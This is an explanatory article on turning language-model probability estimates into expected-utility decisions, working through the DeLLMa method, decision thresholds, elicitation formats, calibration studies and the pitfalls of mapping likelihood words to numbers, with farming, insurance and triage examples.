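# Using a language model's probabilities to make expected-utility decisions

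## Decisions from states, probabilities and utilities

A person can describe a situation to a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, and ask it which action to take. This is direct choice. In an expected-utility procedure, the person instead asks the model how likely the relevant unknown facts are, puts a value on each possible result (sometimes with the model's help), and uses arithmetic outside the model to choose the action. The arithmetic comes from decision theory, which economists, statisticians and philosophers developed for human decisions. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), short for "decision-making large language model assistant", applied it to language models and tested it on farming and investment decisions. Its procedure is the best known of this kind.

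In the slides for their conference talk, also titled *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe asking GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, whether avocados or grapes would earn more the following year for a California farmer with ten acres. The prompt contained a market summary with average yields and prices for both crops. GPT-4 chose grapes, but avocados turned out to be the better crop. The model's stated reasons were that the much higher yield per acre made grapes more profitable, and that grape production had held up under drought while wildfires and water restrictions had hurt avocados.

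The farmer could have caught one error by multiplying yield by price. At 2.87 tons per acre and $2,430 per ton, avocados bring in about $6,970 an acre. Grapes, at 6.92 tons and $908, bring in about $6,280, so avocados were ahead even before considering next year's weather. Liu and colleagues attribute failures like this one to the model's habit of echoing the tone of the material in the prompt, with little reasoning about how conditions might change. That may be right, but here the model also got the multiplication wrong, and its one-word answer, "grape", doesn't show which fault caused the mistake.

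### Actions, states and utilities

An action is one of the options open to the decision maker, here planting avocados or planting grapes. A state is a fact that is unknown at the time of the decision and that affects how good each action turns out to be, such as next season's weather or the price of grapes. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the decision maker, given the state and the action taken. For the farmer it could simply be revenue, price times yield. The expected utility of an action is its average utility over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

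EU(a) = Σ P(state | evidence) × U(state, a)

The sum runs over all the states. P(state | evidence) is the probability of a state given what the decision maker knows, for instance from a crop report, and U(state, a) is the utility of taking action a in that state. The rule is to take the action with the highest sum.

The states must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The formula as written also assumes that the action does not change the states' probabilities. This is a safe assumption for ten acres, which are too few to affect the price of grapes. A grower big enough to affect the price would need a separate set of probabilities for each action.

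Ranking outcomes from best to worst is not enough to choose under uncertainty, because expected utility also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example with a walker, an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. Suppose the walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes the ranking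 of actions.

### Why this is the usual standard

The case for expected utility rests largely on two theorems. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known odds. They proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One of these axioms, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Leonard Savage later dropped the assumption of known odds and derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his theory, a person who would rather bet a prize on rain than on snow considers rain more likely. Anyone whose choices can't be described as maximizing expected utility therefore breaks at least one axiom, and the argument is that rational people don't break them.

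Philosophers dispute that last step, since some violations look sensible. A more practical argument is that over many similar and independent gambles, the average result almost certainly comes close to the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument carries less weight for choices that people make once or twice in a lifetime, or whose results depend on one another. Its entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (choosing good means to one's ends). It lists four main challenges: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are the most difficult of these for language models, because a model's "30%" may mean only "somewhere between 20% and 40%".

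The theorems are about consistency, so a person whose beliefs are coherent but very wrong can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still plant the wrong crop every year. Decision theory is a method for getting from beliefs and values to an action, but the beliefs have to come from somewhere else.

A sound decision based on good beliefs can still end badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that "A decision is therefore a bet" and should be judged by its stakes and odds. People find it hard to judge decisions this way. In the paper's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. When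 the students read that the operation had succeeded, they rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average. When they read that the patient had died, the average was −0.05, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Poker players call judging a decision by its outcome "resulting", according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for transportation agencies.

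Avocados earned more the following year, but that doesn't show that the farmer's choice of grapes was a bad decision, because one season is one draw from many possible seasons. The faulty multiplication is better evidence that it was. Results can still test a method of deciding, but only over many decisions that don't all depend on the same season's weather.

### A worked example: insuring a house

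The slides by Liu and colleagues include a small numerical example. A homeowner can spend $100 on fire insurance that pays $100,000, and the chance of a fire is 5%. A standing house counts as 500,000 and a burnt one as −500,000, plus whatever cash the owner has at the end. For example, an uninsured owner whose house survives still has the $100, for a total of 500,100.

| Action | Fire (5%) | No fire (95%) | Expected utility |
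|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | −400,000 | 500,000 | 455,000 |
| Don't buy | −499,900 | 500,100 | 450,100 |

For the insured owner, the sum is 0.05 × (−400,000) + 0.95 × 500,000 = −20,000 + 475,000 = 455,000. For the uninsured owner, it is 0.05 × (−499,900) + 0.95 × 500,100 = −24,995 + 475,095 = 450,100. The sum is 4,900 higher with insurance. Although buying insurance is the better decision, the insured owner will end up $100 poorer than an uninsured neighbour in 95 cases out of 100.

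No insurer would sell this policy, since it pays out $5,000 on average for a premium of $100. Peterson's *The decision matrix*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, poses a similar question with a $100 premium on a house worth $100,000. Real premiums usually exceed the average payout, so going without insurance has the higher expected value if every dollar counts equally. The usual defence of buying insurance is that money has diminishing marginal utility, so a dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a house. Utilities can reflect this, but only if whoever assigns them takes it into account.

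### The decision threshold

How likely would a fire have to be for the insurance to be worth buying? With two actions and one uncertain event, the whole calculation reduces to a single number, the decision threshold: the probability of the event at which both actions have equal expected utility. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive it from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability of the event. Acting when the event does not happen (a false positive) costs c_FP, and failing to act when it does happen (a false negative) costs c_FN. Then:

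- the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP
- the expected cost of holding back is p × c_FN

Setting these equal gives (1 − p) × c_FP = p × c_FN, and solving for p gives

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Above p*, acting has the lower expected cost. Below it, holding back does.

The costs can be found from a table of utilities by comparing the two actions within each state. If there is no fire, the owner's utility is 500,000 with insurance and 500,100 without it, so needless insurance costs 100. If there is a fire, the utilities are −400,000 and −499,900, so going without insurance costs 99,900. The threshold is 100 / (100 + 99,900) = 0.1%.

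How accurate a probability needs to be depends on the payoffs. The stated chance of fire, 5%, is fifty times the threshold, so an estimate of 1% or 20% would be badly wrong but would still lead the owner to the right action. Near the threshold, an error of a fraction of a percentage point can reverse the choice, but the two actions there have nearly equal expected utility, so a small error loses little of it.

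The threshold also shows how much a recommendation depends on values. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies it to emergency triage, where acting means sending a patient to the emergency department. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/6, about 17%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, about 9%. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 12% chance of needing emergency care can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to send the patient, because they weigh a missed emergency differently.

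A model that answers the triage question directly applies some such ratio implicitly. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognized only about 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other cases. Much of this failure looks like the result of a high, implicit threshold for referral rather than poor diagnosis, because GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly used in the service, ranked patients well when Yamin and colleagues asked it for probabilities alone in their triage study. Across the models they tested, a randomly picked emergency received a higher probability than a randomly picked non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. The threshold does not explain everything, since the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, and the researchers could not rerun the service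 itself.

### DeLLMa's four steps and the reasons for them

Real decisions rarely come with the states and utilities already specified. DeLLMa starts from a description of the user's goal, a list of actions and some background text. It first has the model list the unknown factors that matter, such as weather and supply chains, with a few plausible values for each. The model then forecasts those values using likelihood phrases, which a program converts to numbers. To get utilities, DeLLMa has the model rank pairs of one possible state and one action, then fits numerical scores to the rankings. Finally, a program computes each action's expected utility without using the language model and returns the action with the highest.

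Liu and colleagues justify dividing the work this way on grounds of accuracy and what they call human auditability. In their tests, DeLLMa picked the best action more often than direct choice did. The farmer can also look up the probability of drought used to reach the answer, change it if they disagree, and recompute. GPT-4's explanation for choosing grapes could be inspected too, but correcting a sentence in it would not have changed the choice.

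A small experiment with a newer model also supports the division. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes in a simulated coding-agent environment, and a conventional solver turned the estimates into a plan. The plan took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a plan computed from the true probabilities. When the model picked each move itself with a quick judgment, each task took 32.96 minutes. However, the simulation included a suitable list of states, and drawing up that list is a large part of the difficulty in a real decision.

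Separating the probability estimate from the decision does not guarantee a better choice. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's total loss against the best action under the true probabilities, and splits it into a part due to the model's stated belief and a part due to departing from the action that belief implies. The second part is negative when the departure leads to a better action. Suppose a model puts the chance of fire at 0.05%, half the threshold for buying insurance, when the true chance is 5%. Computing the action from that belief leaves the house uninsured and loses 4,900 in expected utility. If the same model recommends insurance when asked directly, its direct choice is better than the computed one. Given correct utilities, computing the action beats direct choice only if models lose more by departing from their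 stated beliefs than they gain.

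## Choosing the uncertain states and asking the model for its beliefs

The farmer's revenue depends on the weather, the price of each fruit and the yield per acre, so each state must specify all of these. An example is continued drought with minor supply chain disruptions, higher avocado prices and lower avocado yields. DeLLMa builds each state by taking one value from every factor that the model lists, so k factors with ℓ values each (usually fewer than five) give ℓ^k states.

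For the farming decisions, Liu and colleagues used 16 factors: climate, supply chain disruptions, and a price change and a yield change for each of seven fruits. With three values each, that makes 3^16 = 43,046,721 states. Nobody can ask a model for 43 million probabilities. DeLLMa asks for one distribution per factor, which takes only 16 × 3 = 48 judgments, and multiplies them:

P(state) = P(climate) × P(supply chain) × P(apple price) × P(apple yield) × …

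A program then draws a sample of states from this product, because even the computer has no need to go through all 43 million.

### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the factors are independent, meaning that learning the value of one would not change the probabilities of the others. Liu and colleagues assume this "for computational simplicity", but it is clearly false for farming. Suppose the chance of drought is 60% and the chance of lower avocado yields is 50%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 30%. But if yields fall in 75% of droughts and in only 12.5% of other seasons, the overall chance of lower yields is still 50%, while the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%.

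Prices and yields can also depend on each other, since a poor harvest tends to push prices up. This link may be weak for Californian avocados, because Mexico dominates the US market. The average of price times yield equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of price and yield, which is negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. In that case, assuming independence overstates expected revenue and can change which crop ranks first. The assumption doesn't affect expected utility when the utility is a sum of separate contributions from each factor, but revenue is a product.

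One remedy is to ask for each price and yield distribution three times, once for each climate. This raises the number of judgments from 48 to 132, with 14 × 3 × 3 = 126 for price and yield and six for climate and supply chains. Another remedy is to merge related factors, such as by asking about revenue per acre instead of price and yield.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the list of factors matters by removing a random factor and, separately, adding redundant or unrepresentative ones on 120 farming problems. GPT-4 picked the best crop 60.0% of the time with the full procedure, 55.0% with a factor missing and 56.7% with extra ones. For Claude 3, the figures were 40.8%, 34.2% and 35.8%. When they replaced the forecasts with equal probabilities for every value, GPT-4 still scored 58.3%, two problems fewer than with the full procedure. Gemini 1.5 also lost two, while Claude 3 dropped to 32.5%.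 So for two of the three models, the content of the beliefs contributed little, and most of the benefit must have come from other parts of the procedure. However, all 120 problems draw on the same seven fruits and the same season, so differences of a few points may be chance.

### The belief prompt

Liu and colleagues' published prompt begins with the evidence, a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report on the fruit and nut market from September 2021. Each model had condensed the report from 8,721 words to fewer than 700, and the researchers had checked the summaries for errors. The prompt also includes the average Californian price and yield for each fruit. The researchers then ask for "a belief distribution over the future state" and list the 16 factors, with a short definition of each.

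For every factor, the model must give the three most likely values, dividing continuous quantities into three bins. It must attach one of six likelihood labels to each value: very likely, likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely, unlikely or very unlikely. The answer comes back as JSON, a text format that a program can read. This is what GPT-4 returned for climate:

```
"climate condition": {
  "continued drought": "very likely",
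  "mild improvement": "somewhat likely",
  "significant improvement": "unlikely"
}
```

A program replaces the labels with numbers and scales them so that each factor's probabilities add up to 1. In the same answer, GPT-4 rated both lower avocado yields and higher avocado prices "likely". A drought could cause both, but multiplying their probabilities treats them as unrelated.

The prompt also includes a sample answer to illustrate the format. The sample is about climate, with heavy precipitation marked "very likely". GPT-4 did not copy it, but including a made-up answer to one of the real questions seems unwise, and a sample about another topic would illustrate the format just as well.

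### Values that overlap, leave gaps or are too vague

The three values in that sample are drought, heavy precipitation and snowstorm. They overlap, since a season can bring both a drought and a snowstorm, and they leave out an ordinary season. Asking for the "top 3 most likely values" makes such gaps hard to avoid. The program then scales the three probabilities to add up to 1, which gives everything the model left out a probability of zero.

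A catch-all value such as "other" covers possibilities that the list leaves out. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested one on open-ended questions, where models had to list possible answers with probabilities adding up to 1. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. When they removed the option "None of the above", the error rose from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

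The catch-all needs a utility too, and it is hard to say what avocados would earn in an unspecified kind of season. If the catch-all's probability is 3%, the farmer can try a very high utility and a very low one and see whether the ranking changes. A probability as high as 25% means the list of values is too short.

Bins such as "increase" and "decrease" cover every possibility but are too vague to value. If avocados sold for about $2,190 a ton, roughly 10% below the current price, they would bring in $6,280 an acre, the same as grapes. "Decrease" therefore includes both a 3% fall, which would leave avocados ahead, and a 20% fall, which would put them behind. A bin boundary at $2,190 would be better, because the best action changes there. Numerical bins also let us check the forecast after the season by looking up the price, whereas Liu and colleagues had to annotate by hand which values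 had come true.

### Labels, single numbers and full distributions

Labels are easy to read, and they don't suggest more precision than the model has. But they need a conversion table, and six labels allow only six degrees of belief, which is too few for some decisions. For example, the threshold for buying the fire insurance was 0.1%, and "very unlikely" could describe probabilities well above or below it.

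Asking for a single number avoids the conversion, but earlier work reviewed in *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) found that models' stated confidence in an answer is mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of five. One likely reason is that the model considers only the answer it has just given.

Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing three formats: one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a probability for each, and a full distribution over the possible answers. The results below are for multiple-choice questions, mostly on medicine or general academic subjects. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better for both measures.

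| Format | GPT-4.1: Brier score | GPT-4.1: calibration error | Qwen3-4B: Brier score | Qwen3-4B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.426 | 0.425 |
| Two guesses | 0.197 | 0.178 | 0.392 | 0.393 |
| Full distribution | 0.163 | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 |

GPT-4.1 answered 71% to 72% of the questions correctly in all three formats, so the improvement came from the probabilities. Requiring them to add up to 1 was an important part of it, since GPT-4.1's calibration error rose from 0.136 to 0.223 without that requirement. When a program rescaled the unconstrained numbers afterwards, as DeLLMa does with its converted labels, the error fell to 0.109. But on open-ended questions, the error was lower when the model made the probabilities add up to 1 itself (0.100) than when a program rescaled them (0.125).

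The full distribution did worse on competition mathematics, where Qwen3-4B's Brier score rose from 0.240 to 0.298 and its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model working through a proof or calculation arrives at one answer and has no natural alternatives to list. Next year's weather has several plausible values, so it looks more like the cases where the format helped. But all the questions tested already had known answers, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts.

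Jhang tested another way to get a model to spread its answers. The test covered 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models read a caption describing a scene and judged how likely a further statement about the scene was, with and without an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. They gave either a single probability or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. With five estimates, the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) fell in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points.

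The drawback was that, in most configurations, the probabilities also responded less to the new sentence. With a single number, they moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the model. With five estimates, this movement was between 13.7 points smaller and 0.5 points larger. The scenes have no true probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which format is more accurate. Expected utility depends only on the weighted average of the five estimates, because the formula is linear in the probability.

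### Quantiles for prices and yields

When the unknown fact is a number, the model can give quantiles, values that the quantity has a stated chance of falling below. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting test set in a simulated world, asks for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as a civilization's treasury. These five numbers divide the range into six bins with probabilities of 10%, 15%, 25%, 25%, 15% and 10%. With the same percentiles for the price of avocados, a program can estimate the chance that they will sell for less than $2,190 without anyone having to define "decrease".

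Other numerical formats seem to work about equally well. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had models estimate 178 statistics from health, employment and company data, such as the average weight of US adults with certain medical conditions. On o4-mini and GPT-4o, it compared asking for quantiles with asking for a mean and standard deviation or for the parameters of a probability distribution. The format made no consequential difference, so it can be chosen for convenience. Quantiles are hard to misunderstand. The prompt for distribution parameters, by contrast, had to warn models that writing 30 where the formula needs the logarithm of 30 would turn a median of $30 into one of about $10 trillion.

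Whatever the format, the range is likely to be too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news. Well-calibrated intervals would have contained about 90% of the true values. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%. Coverage fell as the numbers grew, and most models covered more than 80% of values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of values above 100,000. A farmer using such intervals would underestimate the chance of a very good or very bad price.

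### One piece of evidence at a time

All of these formats work with a prompt that contains the whole market report. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides up the evidence instead. The method starts from a prior, the probability of each outcome before anyone looks at the evidence. A program computes the prior from past data where a reliable record exists, as for market prices. Otherwise the model usually supplies it in a call that contains no evidence.

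Each piece of evidence then goes to the model in a separate call. The model doesn't give a forecast. It reports how strongly that one item supports or opposes each outcome, and a fixed table converts the reply into a likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the outcome is true. A program combines everything with Bayes' rule:

P(outcome | evidence) ∝ P(outcome) × P(item 1 | outcome) × P(item 2 | outcome) × …

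Suppose the prior probability of drought is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. In the table for yes-or-no outcomes, strong support means the evidence has a probability of 0.85 if the outcome is true and 0.15 if it is false. One report that strongly supports drought multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and raises the probability of drought to 71%. A second, independent report raises it to 93%. But if the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 71%. LEAP therefore has the model identify the source behind each item of evidence and keeps one item per source.

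Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single forecast based on the same evidence, using 347 questions and five models. Accuracy rose for every model, for example from 64.7% to 68.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. The Brier score improved clearly for three models and was close to even for the other two. They then tested the parts of the method on 60 of the questions with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
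|---|---|---|
| One forecast from all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior supplied | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without repeated calls per item | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

Without the prior, LEAP did worse than the ordinary forecast. A model that judges items one by one needs a sensible starting point. Sixty questions is a small sample. In the main comparison, 190 of the 347 questions were fact-finding questions rewritten with answer options, so fewer than half were forecasts. Several of the models were also small, cheap versions.

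LEAP used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a single forecast, but it lets the farmer delete one report, recompute, and see exactly how much that report had changed the probability of drought. LEAP forecasts one target at a time, so it does not solve the problem of independence between factors.

### Asking in a fresh context

When the model is choosing the factors, the prompt has to describe the decision, because the avocado price matters only to someone who might grow avocados. Forecasting the factors doesn't require that description, because P(state | evidence) contains no utilities. The chance of drought is the same for an orchard owner as for a ski resort owner. It therefore makes sense to list the factors in one conversation and ask for their probabilities in a new one that contains only the evidence and the definitions. A model that has already recommended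 grapes may produce forecasts that justify its recommendation, and payoffs in the prompt can shift its stated probabilities even though they are not evidence about the weather.

DeLLMa partly separates the forecast from the decision. Its published belief prompt leaves out the farmer's goal and the list of actions, although the pseudocode for this step includes them. The prompt still includes a statement that the model is a decision maker who must choose the best action, which is unnecessary for a forecast. A grower large enough to affect prices has to mention the action, by asking for the price "if 10,000 more acres of avocados are planted", but can still leave out what each result would be worth.

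The phrase that introduces the evidence also matters. Jhang introduced the same new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of the 15 configurations, "Someone said that" reduced the average movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but a careless introduction to a government report could therefore weaken its effect on the forecast.

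### Averaging several answers

A model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same prompt can return 50% on one run and 70% on the next. Averaging reduces this noise, and for the Brier score the gain has an exact size. If the answers are p₁ to pₙ, their mean is p̄, and y is 1 or 0 depending on what happens, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − variance of the pᵢ

If a model answers 50%, 60% and 70% for an event that happens, the three Brier scores average 0.167, while the mean answer of 60% scores 0.160. This improvement equals the variance of the answers, so averaging helps little when the answers are similar, and it cannot remove an error they all share.

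This may be why the measured benefits vary. Chen and colleagues found that averaging two forecasts based on all the evidence barely helped, lowering the Brier score from 0.2510 to 0.2497. Wang and colleagues drew up to 16 answers per question on a broad academic test. More answers generally improved the confidence scores, and the full distribution matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing method with about a sixth of the computation.

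Each repeated request should ask the model for probabilities rather than its best guess. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares the two approaches for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on the choice of a flight destination from one airport. Repeated requests for a single destination produced almost no variety, even at a setting that makes the output more random, while one request for a distribution produced a varied list. A model may predict drought ten times out of ten because drought is its best guess, even if it gives drought a probability of only 55%.

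Averaging also requires every run to use the same values. DeLLMa's prompt lets the model choose the values and the labels together, so one answer may contain "mild improvement" and another "normal rainfall", with no clear way to combine them. The farmer should choose the values first, then ask for the probabilities several times. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a simple version for survey questions with fixed options: request the distribution three times, discard invalid answers, average the rest and rescale any distribution that doesn't add up to 1. This method also works for labels once a program has converted them to numbers.

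## Turning likelihood words into numbers

GPT-4's forecast that continued drought is "very likely" can't enter an expected-utility calculation until somebody decides what number "very likely" stands for. DeLLMa does this with a label map, a table that assigns a number to each of the six likelihood labels. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues give the numbers as 6 down to 1, in decreasing order of likelihood:

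| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 6 |
| Likely | 5 |
| Somewhat likely | 4 |
| Somewhat unlikely | 3 |
| Unlikely | 2 |
| Very unlikely | 1 |

The later version of the paper mentions the map but omits the numbers.

The numbers are weights, not probabilities. To get probabilities, a program normalizes them, which means dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for that factor:

P(value i) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

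In an example from the conference slides by Liu and colleagues, the weather can be sun, rain or snow, with weights of 1, 4 and 3. Dividing each weight by their sum, 8, gives probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.

GPT-4 labels continued drought "very likely", mild improvement "somewhat likely" and significant improvement "unlikely". These labels have weights of 6, 4 and 2, and dividing each weight by their sum, 12, gives probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. The "very likely" outcome therefore gets only 50%, the same as rain in the slides' example, which is labelled "somewhat likely" and has a weight of 4.

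Other answers that Liu and colleagues published for the farming problem come out even flatter:

| Factor | Values and labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain disruptions | minor: somewhat likely; moderate: likely; severe: somewhat unlikely | 33%, 42%, 25% |
| Avocado price | increase: likely; no change: somewhat likely; decrease: unlikely | 45%, 36%, 18% |
| Avocado yield | increase: unlikely; no change: somewhat likely; decrease: likely | 18%, 36%, 45% |

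With no information, each value would get 33%. The map therefore moves GPT-4's forecasts a long way towards an even split. When Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with equal probabilities, GPT-4 picked almost as many of the best crops, probably in part because the replacement changed little for a factor like supply chains.

### What normalization removes

Normalization keeps only the ratios between the weights. If a model rates three values "very likely", the weights are 6, 6 and 6. If it rates all three "very unlikely", the weights are 1, 1 and 1. Each value gets a probability of one third in both cases. But three "very unlikely" labels suggest that the list leaves out the most likely value, which a person would notice from the labels but couldn't tell from the normalized probabilities.

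The result also depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. Suppose a model rates drought "very likely" and an ordinary season "very unlikely". Drought gets 6/7, or 86%. Now suppose the prompt splits the ordinary season into a dry one and a wet one, and the model rates each "very unlikely". Drought falls to 6/8, or 75%, although the new prompt adds no information about the weather. Splitting the ordinary season into four parts, each rated "very unlikely", would lower drought to 60%.

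Percentages have less of this problem, because a model that gives an ordinary season a 14% chance can divide the 14% between the two parts. A model that labels the season "very unlikely" can't show that each part is less likely still, because "very unlikely" is already the lowest label on the list.

### Probabilities the map cannot produce

The lowest probability that a value can get is the one it receives when its own label is "very unlikely" and every other value is "very likely". The highest comes from the reverse. With n values:

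lowest = 1 / (1 + 6(n − 1))

highest = 6 / (6 + (n − 1))

| Number of values | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/7 (14.3%) | 6/7 (85.7%) |
| 3 | 1/13 (7.7%) | 3/4 (75%) |
| 4 | 1/19 (5.3%) | 2/3 (66.7%) |
| 5 | 1/25 (4%) | 3/5 (60%) |

When the decision threshold lies outside these limits, the model's forecast can't affect the decision. In the triage example, the threshold was 9% when a missed emergency counted ten times as much as an unnecessary visit. Suppose the model chooses labels for two values, "emergency" and "no emergency". The lowest possible probability of an emergency is then 14.3%, so the calculation recommends a visit for every patient, even one with a stubbed toe. If an unnecessary visit instead counts ten times as much as a missed emergency, the threshold is 91%. The highest possible probability is 85.7%, so the calculation never recommends a visit.

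Thresholds just inside the limits are not much better, because few pairs of labels give a probability beyond them. The other triage threshold is 1/6, and only one of the 36 possible pairs puts a patient below it, namely "very unlikely" for an emergency and "very likely" for no emergency.

The map is useless for the fire insurance decision, where the threshold is 0.1%. It can give a value a probability below 0.1% only if the factor has at least 168 values.

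The lower limit also inflates the probabilities of rare events in DeLLMa's own experiments. In the stock-picking problem, the investor buys on December 1, 2023 and sells four weeks later. One factor is natural disasters and other "black swan" events, which are rare shocks with large effects. GPT-4 rated the absence of such an event "likely", a minor impact "somewhat likely" and a major impact "unlikely", which seems sensible. The map converts these labels to 45%, 36% and 18%. If each month independently had an 18% chance of a major shock, the chance of at least one in a year would be 91%, which is too high for events that are rare by definition.

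The equal steps are part of the cause. If each weight is instead double the next one down (32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1), probabilities can range from 3% to 97% with two values and from 1.5% to 94% with three. The climate answer becomes 76% drought, 19% mild improvement and 5% significant improvement. These numbers are closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but they aren't necessarily a better forecast, because the model may use "very likely" for things that happen only half the time.

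### How people read the same words

Several organizations have set numerical definitions for likelihood words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines it as 80% to 95%. Readers don't necessarily follow either definition. When Americans gave numbers for the IPCC's terms as they appear in its reports, the range fitted to their answers for "very likely" was 75% to 100% using one method and started at 65% using another.

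The table compares these meanings with DeLLMa's. The DeLLMa column assumes a factor with two values that have opposite labels, such as "likely" and "unlikely". The readers' column uses the fit in which "very likely" starts at 75%.

| Label | DeLLMa, two values | IPCC definition | American readers of IPCC reports | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 86% | 90–100% | 75–100% | 80–95% |
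| Likely | 71% | 66–100% | 40–75% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 29% | 0–33% | 15–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 14% | 0–10% | 0–15% | 5–20% |

DeLLMa's numbers fall within both the readers' and the directive's ranges for all four labels. Mapping the labels to scores from 6 down to 1 is therefore reasonable for a yes-or-no question with a threshold well inside the limits, but problems arise when there is a third possible value.

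Replacing DeLLMa's arbitrary map with one based on a survey barely changes the probabilities in the climate answer. The midpoints of the survey readers' ranges are 87.5% for "very likely" and 27.5% for "unlikely". The survey did not cover "somewhat likely", so this example assumes 50%. The three values add up to 165%, and normalizing them gives drought a probability of 53%, mild improvement 30% and significant improvement 17%. DeLLMa's map gave 50%, 33% and 17%. Any value for "somewhat likely" between 40% and 57.5% keeps drought between 51% and 56%.

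GPT-4's labels, in their ordinary meaning, contradict one another. If drought is very likely, the other two values must share the remaining probability, and neither can be "somewhat likely". Normalization resolves the contradiction by shrinking all three numbers in proportion. Another way preserves the ordinary meaning of "very likely" by leaving drought at 87.5% and dividing the remaining 12.5% between the other values in the ratio of 50 to 27.5, which gives them about 8% and 4%.

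The farmer's decision can depend on which of these numbers they use. Suppose a contract for extra water costs $300 an acre and saves $500 an acre in a drought. On average, the contract saves more than it costs only if the probability of drought is above 300/500, or 60%, so the farmer should buy it at 87.5% but not at 53%. We can't tell from GPT-4's labels which number is right, if either. The labels may only rank the three values against one another, with "very likely" marking the highest.

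A program can at least detect the contradiction by converting each label to the probability it ordinarily means and adding these up before normalizing. If the total is 165%, the labels are too high to be literal probabilities. Three "very unlikely" labels at 7.5% each add up to only 22.5%, which suggests a missing value. In either case, the program can ask the model again instead of rescaling the answer.

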